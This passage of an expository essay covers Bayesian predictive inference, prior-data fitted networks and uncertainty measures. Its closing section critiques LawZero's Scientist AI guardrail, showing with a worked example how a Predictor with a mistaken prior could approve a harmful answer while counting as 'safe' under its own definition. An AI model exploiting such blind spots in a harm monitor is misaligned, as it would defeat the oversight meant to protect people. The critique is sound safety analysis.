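The values from the different runs form the martingale posterior. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, and forecasts under Laplace's rule have this property. After seven heads in ten flips, the forecast is 2/3. It rises to 9/13 if the next simulated flip lands heads and falls to 8/13 if it lands tails, so the expected next forecast is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3. The simulated flips therefore add no information on average, but each run ends at a different frequency.

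For Laplace's rule, these frequencies follow a Beta(8,4) distribution, which is the posterior from a uniform prior. Doob showed in 1949 that the two distributions match whenever the forecasts come from a prior and a suitable likelihood. Fong and colleagues demonstrate this with ten observations from a normal distribution. The exact posterior has mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.30, and simulating 1,000 further observations in each run gives almost the same distribution.

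The forecasts can also come from a rule that nobody derived from a prior. The simplest such rule uses the raw frequency, which gives 7/10 for the eleventh flip and then either 8/11 or 7/11 for the twelfth, depending on the eleventh. This version is called the Bayesian bootstrap. For the coin, the simulated frequencies follow a Beta(7,3) distribution, which is the posterior from the improper prior 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so this rule has an implicit prior too.

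The approach is more useful for complicated data, where it is hard to interpret parameters or choose priors for them. The quantity of interest can be a median or anything else computable from complete data. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists extensions to quantile regression, time series and mixture models.

*A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes, 2024) applies the method to choosing between models. At each step, the algorithm finds the model that best fits the data so far, draws an observation from it and adds it to the data. The proportion of runs that end with a given model serves as that model's posterior probability. The user doesn't have to assign prior probabilities to the models, but must choose a criterion for the best fit. That criterion has to pick the correct model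 given enough data, which excludes leave-one-out cross-validation.

Fong and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the forecasts is still subjective, though in their view no more so than choosing a likelihood. They assume that the real data are independent draws from an unknown true distribution, and they interpret the martingale posterior as subjective uncertainty about a true value. Their method therefore does not use a true prior but still assumes a true data-generating distribution.

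### Conditionally identically distributed sequences

People who write down forecasts directly may find it hard to make them exchangeable. Fong and colleagues therefore require only that the simulated observations be conditionally identically distributed, or c.i.d. Given the data so far, every future observation must have the same distribution:

P(Xₙ₊ₖ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(Xₙ₊₁ = x | x₁, …, xₙ) for every k ≥ 1

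A sequence is conditionally identically distributed (c.i.d.) exactly when its forecasts form a martingale. Every exchangeable sequence is c.i.d., but some c.i.d. sequences are not exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might multiply the probability of heads by 0.9 after each coin flip, then add 0.1 if the flip landed heads. If the current forecast is p, the expected next one is 0.9p + 0.1p = p, so the sequence is c.i.d. But it is not exchangeable, because the forecast depends on the order of the flips. Starting from 0.5, a head and then a tail lead to a forecast of 0.495, while a tail and then a head lead to 0.505.

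Under a c.i.d. rule, the forecasts and the observed frequencies still converge to the same limit, with probability one under the rule itself. The sequence also becomes closer to exchangeable as it grows. But a martingale posterior based on such a rule need not match an ordinary Bayesian posterior when the data are finite.

Battiston and Cappello (2026), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales*, relax the condition further. They let the forecast for the next observation differ slightly from the forecast for the one after it, provided the expected total of these differences is finite. Their wider class includes kernel estimators, which spread the weight of each observation over nearby values, and a version of random forests, a machine-learning method.

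### Pretrained sequence models

A language model also produces forecasts without an explicit prior, since it is trained to predict the next item in a sequence. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies de Finetti's ideas to transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. If a trained network treats its observations as exchangeable, letting it generate a long continuation of the data amounts to drawing a parameter value from a posterior. The variation between continuations then measures the uncertainty about the parameter. In one of the paper's examples, a system assesses a patient's mental state by using the patient's answers to some questions to simulate the answers to the rest.

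The observations here are whole units such as documents or question-and-answer pairs, since the order of words within a sentence matters. The predictions of standard transformers also depend on the order of the units. Ye and Namkoong tried three remedies: shuffling the training data, adding a penalty for sensitivity to order, and changing which earlier items the network can use for each prediction. The last worked best, bringing the simulated posteriors much closer to the exact ones with a network that had 41 times fewer parameters. The tests used what the researchers call "contrived yet principled examples", for which the exact posterior was available.

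Ye and Namkoong describe the training as a form of empirical Bayes, the approach the motor insurer used to forecast claims, with many training sequences in place of the insurer's drivers. If each sequence came from flipping a different coin from the Beta(50,50) mint, a well-trained network would forecast heads with a probability of about 0.518 after seven heads in ten flips. Its hidden prior would be close to the true frequencies at the mint, although it was trained only on flips. The same forecast could be poor for a coin from somewhere else.

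### Rules that define a distribution and rules that estimate one

Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues (2026), in *Some Cautionary Tales About Bayesian Predictive Inference*, warn that statisticians use the term "predictive distribution" for two things. In the first, a forecasting rule defines the probability distribution P of the whole sequence, as Laplace's rule did above when its forecasts were multiplied together, so the forecasts are conditional probabilities under P by construction. In the second, P is unknown but assumed to have some structure, such as exchangeability. The rule then estimates an unknown distribution μ, such as a coin's actual chance of heads, and Dreassi and colleagues think its outputs should not be called predictive distributions.

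The raw frequency of heads is a sensible estimator, because it converges to the coin's chance of heads, but it is "a very bad choice" as a definition of P. If the first flip lands heads, the observed frequency is 1, so P makes heads certain on the second flip, and in general every later flip must match the first.

Dreassi and colleagues find it unclear which meaning applies to the work of Fong and colleagues, who use the raw frequency in the Bayesian bootstrap. This use is partly defensible because the bootstrap applies the rule only after the real data are in. When they start from seven heads and three tails, the simulated flips are exchangeable and their frequencies vary reasonably. But if the forecaster had used the same rule from the beginning, the ten real flips would have had probability zero, so the rule cannot represent what the forecaster believed about the whole sequence.

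Two rules can also agree in the long run and still define different distributions. After n flips, the raw frequency and Laplace's forecast differ by at most 1/(n + 2). But using the raw frequency to define P makes every flip the same, while using Laplace's forecast gives the coin's probability of heads a uniform prior.

Saying that a forecast matches or misses a target usually presupposes an unknown distribution that exists independently of the rule. If the rule defines P, its forecasts cannot be wrong about P, except through errors in calculating or approximating them. Even when P is unknown, a forecast can have more than one target. For the mint's coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, μ gives 0.6, but the conditional probability of heads under the true P after seven heads in ten flips is 0.518. Dreassi and colleagues would treat the 0.667 from Laplace's rule as an estimate of 0.6.

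Making 0.518 the target requires assuming a true prior, meaning that the distribution of μ under P is also a fact. Someone who assumes only that the flips are independent, with a fixed but unknown chance of heads, has only 0.6 as a target.

### Coherent rules that forecast badly

Any set of forecasts, one for each possible history of flips, defines some joint distribution, so a rule can be coherent and still forecast badly. Orbanz and Roy similarly point out that de Finetti's theorem does not help in choosing a prior for an exchangeable rule, because every distribution Q is the prior for some exchangeable sequence. The table compares four coherent rules for a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6.

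| Forecast of heads | Long-run frequencies the rule allows | Extra log loss per flip in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| (h + 1)/(n + 2) | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | Only 0.5 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 × old forecast, plus 0.1 after heads | Only 0 or 1 | About 0.03 |
| Raw frequency after the first flip | Only 0 or 1 | Infinite |

The third rule is a moving average in which each flip moves the forecast a tenth of the way toward the result. A forecaster who uses it must be certain that the coin will eventually land the same way every time. Under the forecaster's own beliefs, the forecast is a martingale between 0 and 1, so it must converge, and it can converge only if the gap between forecast and result disappears. If a real coin keeps landing both ways, the forecast never converges, and in the long run it does worse than a constant forecast of 0.5.

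Fortini and Petrone note that a rule whose forecast never changes converges immediately but learns nothing. They regard finding rules that balance convergence and learning well as an open problem. The convergence theorems do not solve it, since their guarantees hold only under the forecaster's own P.

Laplace's rule has been criticized for similar reasons because, as with the ravens, it gives a low probability to a long run of further successes. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who calculated that after 100 successes the odds are 1,000 to 101 against another 1,000 in a row. De Morgan thought this result was rational for someone with no other information, but pointed out that people also know that nature tends to follow uniform laws. Jeffreys objected that the rule "does not correspond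 to my state of belief or anybody else's".

In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the other prior from the raven example, which puts half its weight on the hypothesis that every trial succeeds. The resulting rule is more plausible for a law of nature, but it would be a poor choice for an ordinary coin that had landed heads ten times. Both rules are exchangeable, so coherence gives no reason to prefer one. The choice depends on what people know about laws of nature and coins.

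## Neural networks and uncertainty measures that rely on an assumed prior

People can write what they know about coins or laws of nature into a program that simulates data. Prior-data fitted networks are neural networks trained entirely on such simulations. The program's distribution over datasets serves as the prior. Müller and colleagues expect these networks to dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction.

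### Training on simulated datasets

For coins, the training would go as follows:

1. Draw a chance of heads θ from the chosen prior, for example the uniform one.
2. Simulate eleven flips of a coin with that chance.
3. Give the network ten of the flips and have it forecast the other one.
4. Adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce its log loss on that flip, then start again with a new coin.

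The posterior predictive has the lowest average log loss, so enough rounds of training should bring the network's forecasts close to it. The weights then stay fixed, and a user who enters ten flips of a real coin gets a forecast immediately. If seven of the ten flips are heads, the forecast probability of heads on the next flip would be about 0.667 with a uniform training prior and 0.518 with Beta(50,50).

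The designers need only a program that produces datasets and never have to calculate a likelihood, so they can use much more complicated priors than other Bayesian methods can handle. The best-known example is TabPFN, which predicts one column of a table from the others. Its training program builds a random graph in which each node computes a noisy function of other nodes, then uses the values at randomly chosen nodes as the columns of a table. Müller and colleagues report that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in five seconds than any rival method did after four hours of tuning.

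The program draws the parameters and then the data, so a true prior and a true likelihood exist, but only for the simulated datasets. TabPFN's prior was built to predict well on tables, not derived from a survey of real ones. TabPFN's success shows that this prior is useful, but other priors might be equally useful and give different forecasts.

### Three sources of error

When people use such a network on real data, its forecasts can be poor for several reasons. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, separate three of them:

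- Amortization error is the KL divergence from the posterior predictive under the training prior to the network's forecast, averaged over simulated tasks.
- Context error is the loss that even the exact posterior predictive suffers because each dataset is finite.
- Prior error arises because real tasks do not follow the training prior.

Let R be the network's average log loss on real tasks, and H the average loss of someone who knew the true probabilities in every task. The decomposition is

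R − H = coverage + λ (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

where λ is the share of real tasks that lie within the range of the training prior. The coverage, transport and off-support terms make up the prior error. Coverage measures how far real tasks are from the nearest task that the prior allows. Transport is positive if real tasks tend to be ones on which the network does badly. The off-support term compares the network with the nearest allowed task, and it can be negative, because networks sometimes generalise beyond their training prior. Hülskamp and colleagues cite experiments on linear regression in which transformers trained on a sufficiently varied set of tasks stopped matching the posterior predictive for that set and matched the one for a wider family.

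The name "prior error" can mislead. Suppose a network reproduced the uniform-prior forecasts exactly, and somebody used it at the Beta(50,50) mint with ten flips per coin. Its average loss would exceed that of someone who knew each coin's chance by 0.039 nats. The amortization and coverage errors are zero and λ is 1, since the uniform prior allows every chance of heads. The rest of the loss can be divided in two ways:

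| Comparison | Loss from limited data | Loss from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| The decomposition above | 0.0385 | 0.0005 |
| Against the mint's true posterior predictive | 0.0045 | 0.0345 |

The decomposition calculates the context error under the training prior, so nearly all the loss is attributed to having only ten flips. But someone with the mint's own prior would have lost just 0.0045 nats from the same flips. The loss from choosing the wrong prior is the 0.0345 in the second row, and calculating it requires the distribution of real tasks. Nobody knows that distribution for real tables, and Hülskamp and colleagues say that measuring the prior-error terms remains an open problem.

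### How closely networks match their targets

Amortization error is easier to study because it concerns only simulated tasks, but nobody can calculate the exact posterior predictive for priors like TabPFN's. Calculating the likelihood would require averaging over hidden nodes, and the number of nodes varies between graphs. Earlier comparisons used simpler priors and small datasets, and their reference method sometimes made worse predictions than the network it was meant to check.

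Hülskamp and colleagues therefore designed a prior that was realistic but manageable. Each table had four feature columns, some drawn from normal distributions and others from the generator used to train TabICL, another network for tables. A small random neural network, with two hidden layers and standard normal weights, turned the features into the probability of a yes-or-no label. They trained versions of TabICL on these tables and tested them on 512 new tasks for each size of random network, with between 4 and 4,096 labelled rows.

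They computed the reference distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from a posterior by taking many small random steps. They ran 24 chains per task, each with 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps, and averaged the resulting forecasts. Adding chains beyond about 12 hardly improved the reference.

The networks came close to the reference at every size, but their log loss was slightly higher. The gap came mostly from a few inputs, most of them near the boundary between the two labels. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total KL divergence with 64 labelled rows, and for over 80% with 1,024 or more.

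Forecasts can differ clearly from the target even when the gap in average log loss is small. With 4,096 rows, the network's divergence from the reference was 5.5 times that of a single chain, and for over a third of inputs its forecast lay outside the range of all 24 chains. For a network that had seen fewer large tables in training, the ratio was 11. The first network and the reference were still both well calibrated on average. As with the forecaster who always said 0.5, good calibration did not mean that the forecasts were close to the posterior predictive.

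The researchers also multiplied the features by 1.5, 2 or 3. Since they had drawn the features independently of the labelling network, the correct posterior did not change. But such large values were rare in training, and the gap grew. The posterior predictive therefore describes the trained network's forecasts well only for the kinds of input that were common in the simulations.

Production networks have no reference to compare against, but researchers can compare several networks trained separately on the same prior. If two networks give different forecasts for the same input, at most one can be exactly right about their common target. In one test with small models, increasing the training data beyond about 10,000 simulated datasets only reduced the share of predictions on which pairs of networks disagreed from 9.1% to 7.6%. Averaging eight full-size networks improved the log score by roughly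 0.8% over a typical member. The networks also disagreed more on datasets outside the range of their prior, with a median divergence of 0.0043 nats compared with 0.0011 inside it. Agreement would not prove the networks right, since they could all share the same error.

### Evidence from the query itself

The case a network is asked to forecast can itself be evidence. Suppose each dataset consists of coins from one of two equally likely mints. At the first mint, 90% of the coins are heavy, and every coin has a 0.7 chance of heads whatever its weight. At the second, 10% are heavy, and every coin has a 0.3 chance. Before seeing any flips, someone who ignored the coin's weight would forecast a 0.5 chance of heads. But a heavy coin has a 90% probability of being from the first mint, so the forecast given its weight is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

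Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that standard training targets the second kind of forecast, although the literature has usually assumed the first. The two are always equal if the prior is separable, meaning that it draws the distribution of features independently of the rule that produces labels. The priors behind TabPFN and TabICL are not separable. For labelled data d and a query with features x, the difference between the forecasts is

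Cov[ p(y | x), p(x) ] / E[ p(x) ]

where the covariance and the average are over the posterior given d alone. In the example, this is 0.08/0.5 = 0.16.

Which forecast is right depends on how the query arose. If a heavy coin turned up at random, its weight is evidence about which mint it is, and 0.66 is correct. If somebody asked the mint for a heavy coin, the weight is not evidence about the mint, and the forecast should be 0.5. This matters when an algorithm uses a network's forecasts to choose its next experiment, since the network treats the chosen settings as if they had occurred naturally. It also matters when measuring amortization error. In one of Kobialka and colleagues' examples, using the wrong reference would have overstated the error by a factor of about 95. The tests by Hülskamp and colleagues avoided this problem because their prior was separable.

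The effect of a single query usually disappears as labelled data accumulate. But if no task in the prior is true, a non-separable prior can cause lasting errors. Suppose the coins come from a third mint, where 90% are heavy and the chance of heads is 0.3. The first mint in the prior has the right weights but the wrong chance of heads, which gives a loss of 0.34 nats per coin. The second has the right chance but the wrong weights, which gives a loss of 1.76 nats per coin. The posterior therefore concentrates on the first mint, and the predicted chance of heads is 0.7, even though the prior included a mint with the correct chance. With a separable prior, the prediction would have converged to 0.3.

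Separable priors have a disadvantage too, because they prevent a network from using unlabelled rows to learn about labels. Kobialka and colleagues trained a version of TabICL to use these rows and improved its accuracy on real datasets by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. They do not know whether non-separable priors help or harm current production networks overall.

### A hidden assumption in causal estimates

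A complicated simulator can also contain assumptions that its designers never intended. Suppose doctors give radiotherapy mainly to patients with large tumours. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients would then make the treatment look worse than it is. Statisticians call this confounding. One measure of it is the gap between the treatment's true average effect and the difference in average outcomes between the two groups.

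Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, examined the priors behind three networks that can estimate treatment effects. They simulated 512 datasets of 10,000 cases for each setting and found that their measure of confounding was usually close to zero. Bayesian priors often produce little confounding, partly because they draw the treatment rule and the outcome separately, so the two rarely depend on the same patient characteristics. The resulting posterior favours explanations with little confounding, which can bias the estimated effect. This bias may shrink very slowly as data accumulate, or not at all, and nobody can calculate its exact size for these networks.

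Melnychuk and colleagues correct the estimate after training. They add a weighted average of the network's errors on the observed outcomes, giving more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unlikely for them. Under certain conditions, the corrected posterior agrees with a standard frequentist estimate in large samples, whatever the prior. In simulations with TabPFN, the error that must vanish for this result to hold mostly shrank as the data grew, but rose again beyond about 5,000 cases. The correction is meant to remove the prior's influence, so it does not require the prior to be true.

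### Mutual information and the coin

Researchers also use assumed priors to measure how much a forecaster has left to learn. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the outcome. A forecast alone does not show how much of each there is. Someone who knows that a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads gives the same forecast as someone with a uniform prior who has seen seven heads in ten flips, but only the second person could improve it by flipping the coin more. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, raise this problem for prior-data fitted networks and simulate further data to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

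The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between the parameter and the next outcome:

I(θ; y | x) = H(y | x) − E[ H(y | θ) ]

The first term is the entropy of the forecast. The second is the average entropy that would remain for someone who learned θ, with the average taken over the posterior. For a Beta(a, b) posterior with whole numbers a and b, this second term is

S(a + b) − [a S(a) + b S(b)] / (a + b), where S(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

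After seven heads in ten flips, the uniform prior leads to Beta(8,4). The second term is then 3.103 − 2.506 = 0.597, and the mutual information is 0.637 − 0.597 = 0.040 nats. The same calculation for other priors gives:

| Prior | Entropy of the forecast | Average entropy if θ were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.637 | 0.597 | 0.040 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.043 |
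| Beta(50,50) | 0.692 | 0.688 | 0.0045 |

The people with the uniform and Beta(50,50) priors have seen the same flips, but their epistemic uncertainty differs by a factor of nearly nine. The mutual information is roughly 1/[2(a + b + 1)], so it depends mostly on the total number of real and imaginary flips. The person with the uniform prior would need nearly a hundred more real flips to bring their mutual information down to 0.0045.

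In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, Simeone and Romano (2025) point out that this calculation uses the assumed prior and likelihood. They conclude that it meaningfully measures epistemic uncertainty only if both are well specified. They also describe the posterior predictive as "the true data distribution given the training dataset", a description that requires the same assumption.

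If the coin came from the Beta(50,50) mint, someone who already uses the mint's prior would actually gain 0.0045 nats on average from learning its chance of heads. Someone with the uniform prior would expect to gain 0.040, but their average loss would actually fall from 0.739 to 0.688, a gain of 0.051. The measure understates this benefit because it assumes the prior is right.

A wrong likelihood can do more damage, as it did for the analyst who fitted a single normal distribution to data from two clusters. After 100 observations, the mutual information between the mean and the next observation is ½ log(1 + 1/100), or 0.005 nats, so more data would barely improve the forecast within this model. However, the forecast is still about 1.37 nats worse than the data-generating distribution. A better model could remove that loss, but mutual information does not count it as epistemic uncertainty.

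### Whether the measure captures ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information would be a poor measure of ignorance even without these problems. They think epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when a person's distribution over θ is uniform, since people usually take this to mean complete ignorance. For a coin, the uniform distribution gives a mutual information of 0.28 bits. But someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, and thinks these equally likely, has the maximum of 1 bit, despite clearly knowing something about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures disagreement between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

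They also expect the measure to stay the same if a distribution over θ moves without changing its spread, but it changes slightly. A uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.039 bits, while one between 0.45 and 0.85 gives 0.043 bits.

Another objection concerns the aleatoric part. If a coin has a fixed chance of heads, learning about the coin does not change the randomness of its flips. But the estimate of that randomness is an average over the posterior, so it changes with every flip. In image classification experiments, Wimmer and colleagues increased the training data from 1% to 100% of what was available. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty should have risen towards a constant level, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy collapsed while the estimated epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed low. The results also depended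 on how the posterior was approximated. For images unlike any in the training data, one approximation gave about five times as much total uncertainty as another.

Defenders of the measure can answer the first objection by arguing that a uniform distribution on θ need not represent complete ignorance, since uniformity depends on the choice of scale. Jaynes used the prior 1/[θ(1 − θ)] for someone who does not know whether both results are possible. Proper distributions that approach this prior put nearly all their weight close to 0 and 1, and their mutual information approaches 1 bit. Under Jaynes's definition of ignorance, the measure therefore gives the result that Wimmer and colleagues want.

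Mutual information measures how much a person expects learning θ to reduce their log loss on the next outcome. For a coin with either two heads or two tails, learning θ would remove all uncertainty about the next flip, so a high value is correct. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and dispute only the interpretation. Mutual information also has a factual meaning when the prior is a real frequency. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that their context error equals the mutual information between the task and the label, given the data and the query. On simulated tasks, this error is the average loss from having limited data.

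Subjectivists can add that the uncertainty measure ought to depend on the prior. Someone who is sure that a coin is nearly fair believes there is little left to learn about it, and a low value describes that belief accurately. But a mistaken person can be just as confident, so a low value doesn't show that a forecast is reliable.

### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues, in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose starting with a decision and the loss each outcome would bring. A person's uncertainty is then the loss they expect from the action that seems best to them. This uncertainty is the entropy if they report a probability and the penalty is log loss, and the variance if they estimate a number under squared error. If they call heads or tails and lose one point for a wrong call, it is the probability of being wrong, which is 0.333 for the person with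 the uniform prior after seven heads in ten flips.

New data are valuable to the extent that they reduce this expected loss. One more flip has no value to the person calling heads or tails, because even if it landed tails, the forecast would fall only to 8/13 and the best call would still be heads. If the same person had to report a probability under log loss, one more flip would reduce the expected loss by about 0.003 nats, and an unlimited number would reduce it by 0.040. The amount of reducible uncertainty therefore depends on the decision and on how much data will arrive.

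These values are still the person's own expectations. To define the true expected reduction, Bickford Smith and colleagues average over new data from the process that really generates them. Suppose the coin's chance of heads is 0.6. With unlimited flips, the forecast would approach 0.6 and its entropy would approach 0.673:

| Prior | Entropy now | Entropy after unlimited flips | True reduction | Mutual information |
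|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.637 | 0.673 | −0.036 | 0.040 |
| Beta(50,50) | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.019 | 0.0045 |

For the person with the uniform prior, more data would increase the entropy, because the first ten flips happened to make the coin look more biased than it is. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore treat mutual information as an estimate of the long-run reduction in entropy, and this estimate can be far off when data are scarce.

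Their definition requires a real data-generating process but not a true prior over θ. But in practice people do not know that process, so they have to simulate new data from their own model, which brings the assumed prior back into the estimate. The researchers therefore recommend testing forecasts against outcomes from outside the model.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also explain why mutual information can be useful even when it is a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty. In active learning, where an algorithm chooses which data to collect next, choosing cases by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing those with the highest forecast entropy, even in settings where entropy was the better estimate of that reduction. They suggest that active learning depends on what the next few observations will reveal about the parameters, which mutual information estimates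 more accurately.

A choice between two coins shows the advantage of mutual information over entropy. One coin is known to be fair, so its forecast has an entropy of 0.693 and its mutual information is zero. The other has landed heads in seven of ten flips. Its entropy is lower than the fair coin's under either a uniform or a Beta(50,50) prior, so someone choosing by entropy would flip the fair coin and learn nothing. Mutual information is higher for the second coin under both priors, even though its value differs between them by a factor of nearly nine.

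The prior can still change the choice when both coins are uncertain. If one coin has had ten flips and another thirty, a person with a uniform prior for both would learn more from the first. With a Beta(50,50) prior for the first coin and a uniform prior for the second, the values are about 0.0045 and 0.015 nats, so the second coin becomes the better choice.

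## The Bayesian posterior as a training target in the Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit he founded, to train a network towards a Bayesian posterior about the real world. Prior-data fitted networks have a known prior because somebody wrote the program that simulates their training data, but no such program exists for the real world.

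The central component of Scientist AI, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the Predictor returns 0.05. LawZero hopes that such a system could forecast the effects of actions without having goals of its own, and could block outputs likely to cause harm.

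### The prior, the data and the target

Much of what people write is false, so a Predictor that treated its training text as fact would learn many errors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore begins by rewriting the text as true statements. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems can be stated as facts, while everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward is recorded as something the society wrote in 2025. Whether the claim is true remains a hidden variable, to which the Predictor must assign a probability.

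For hidden variables like this, the prior can strongly affect the posterior. Suppose a source would report a discovery with probability 0.9 if it were real and 0.1 if it were not. After one report, a prior probability of 0.5 that the discovery is real would rise to 0.9, while a prior of 0.01 would rise only to 0.083.

The paper's main symbols all have counterparts in the coin example:

| Symbol | Meaning | Counterpart for the street coin |
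|---|---|---|
| P₀ | The prior over causal models and statements | A uniform distribution over the chance of heads |
| Dₙ | The fixed dataset of n true statements | Seven heads in ten flips |
| Pₙ | The posterior, P₀ conditioned on Dₙ | A forecast of 0.667 |
| P\* | The unknown true distribution | The coin's own chance of heads, say 0.6 |
| Q | The trained Predictor | A network's estimate of 0.667 |

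A causal model here is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others and on random noise. P₀ gives every such program a positive probability. Bengio and colleagues call a causal model W correct if P₀(· | W) = P\*(·), and they assume that at least one correct model exists. Since W is itself one of the variables, P\*(W) = P₀(W | W) = 1 for any correct W. P\* therefore puts all its weight on correct models, like a prior for the street coin that puts all its weight on 0.6. It serves as a data-generating distribution and does not specify how to distribute belief over models before seeing the data.

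The training objective J measures how far a Predictor is from its target. It has to satisfy

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

One objective that meets this condition is a weighted sum, over all queries, of the KL divergences from Pₙ's answers to Q's. Calculating this sum requires already knowing Pₙ, so the designers need an objective they can evaluate from the prior and the data. Part of their plan is to penalise inconsistencies between the Predictor's answers.

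The law of total probability is one such check. For the coin that might have come from either of two mints, weighting each mint's forecast by its probability gave 0.582. If the Predictor gave those same weights and forecasts but answered 0.7 when asked directly, at least one of its answers would have to change. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which studies this kind of consistency in current language models, points out that if a predictor violates the law, its answers depend on how someone breaks up the question.

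Consistency alone cannot identify Pₙ, because people with different priors can all be consistent. The minimiser is unique only once the designers have chosen the prior P₀. For example, a uniform prior and a Beta(50,50) prior would give different targets, and both would satisfy the requirement on J.

### Honest answers that are wrong

Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". An honest answer depends only on the prior, the models and the data, not on the effects of giving it. They accept that Pₙ can be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a misspecified model, but still call it honest because it has no separate policy about what to report.

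Honesty in this sense can conflict with accuracy in a single case. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.6, a Predictor with a uniform prior that reported 0.6 to please a customer would be closer to the truth than one that reported 0.667, but it would be less honest, and J would penalise it. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game, which makes the prediction accurate but not honest. To avoid rewarding such behaviour, the designers would train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never select it based on what happens after people use its answers.

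Pₙ is guaranteed to be non-strategic whatever the prior, but it will be calibrated, meaning that its forecasts match real frequencies, only if the prior and the models are close enough to the world. For example, an honest Predictor with a uniform prior would be badly calibrated at the Beta(50,50) mint.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio writes that more computing power can bring estimates closer to "the true Bayesian posteriors" without requiring ever more data. A true posterior here is the exact distribution that the chosen prior and the data imply. More computing power can reduce approximation errors, but it cannot correct the prior.

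The same distinction applies to statements about probabilities. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio turns an uncertain event, such as future harm, into a definite question by asking whether its posterior probability lies in some range. For example, "the posterior probability of heads is between 0.66 and 0.67" is true under the uniform prior and false under Beta(50,50). A Predictor could answer such questions perfectly and still forecast the coin badly.

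### Safety measured against the posterior

The proposal uses the Predictor as its own guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty* concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit, A_safe. At any step of training,

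P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar loss, and C is an upper bound on how much training can increase that share. The theorem follows in a few lines from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, since the theorem doesn't assume independence. For C, they argue that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors.

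But a mistake here means a departure from Pₙ. If the prior and data lead Pₙ to underestimate a hazard, a perfectly trained Predictor will also underestimate it every time, without any coordination.

Suppose an industrial process has a 5% chance of releasing toxic gas on every run, but has run ten times without doing so. Somebody will run it once more if the system gives an answer. If the system withholds the answer, the probability of harm is 0.1%. The guardrail's threshold is 3.

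| Distribution used | Chance of an accident | Increase in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pₙ from a uniform prior | 1/12 | 4.5 | Withhold |
| Pₙ with half the prior weight on "never" and the rest uniform | 1/144 | 1.9 | Release |
| P\* | 1/20 | 4.0 | Withhold |

Under the prior in the second row, taken from the raven example, an honest calculation leads to releasing the answer. The data contain no sign of danger, and even a process with a 5% accident rate has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without an accident.

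The definition of "dangerous" would not reveal the problem either, because the paper calculates the increase in harm using Pₙ. If A_safe is also 3, the system in the second row is safe by definition, although its answer actually raises the log-odds of harm by 4.0. Because many small, acceptable risks could add up, Bengio and colleagues also assume that a system following Pₙ exactly would stay within A_safe over its whole period of use, but that condition uses Pₙ too.

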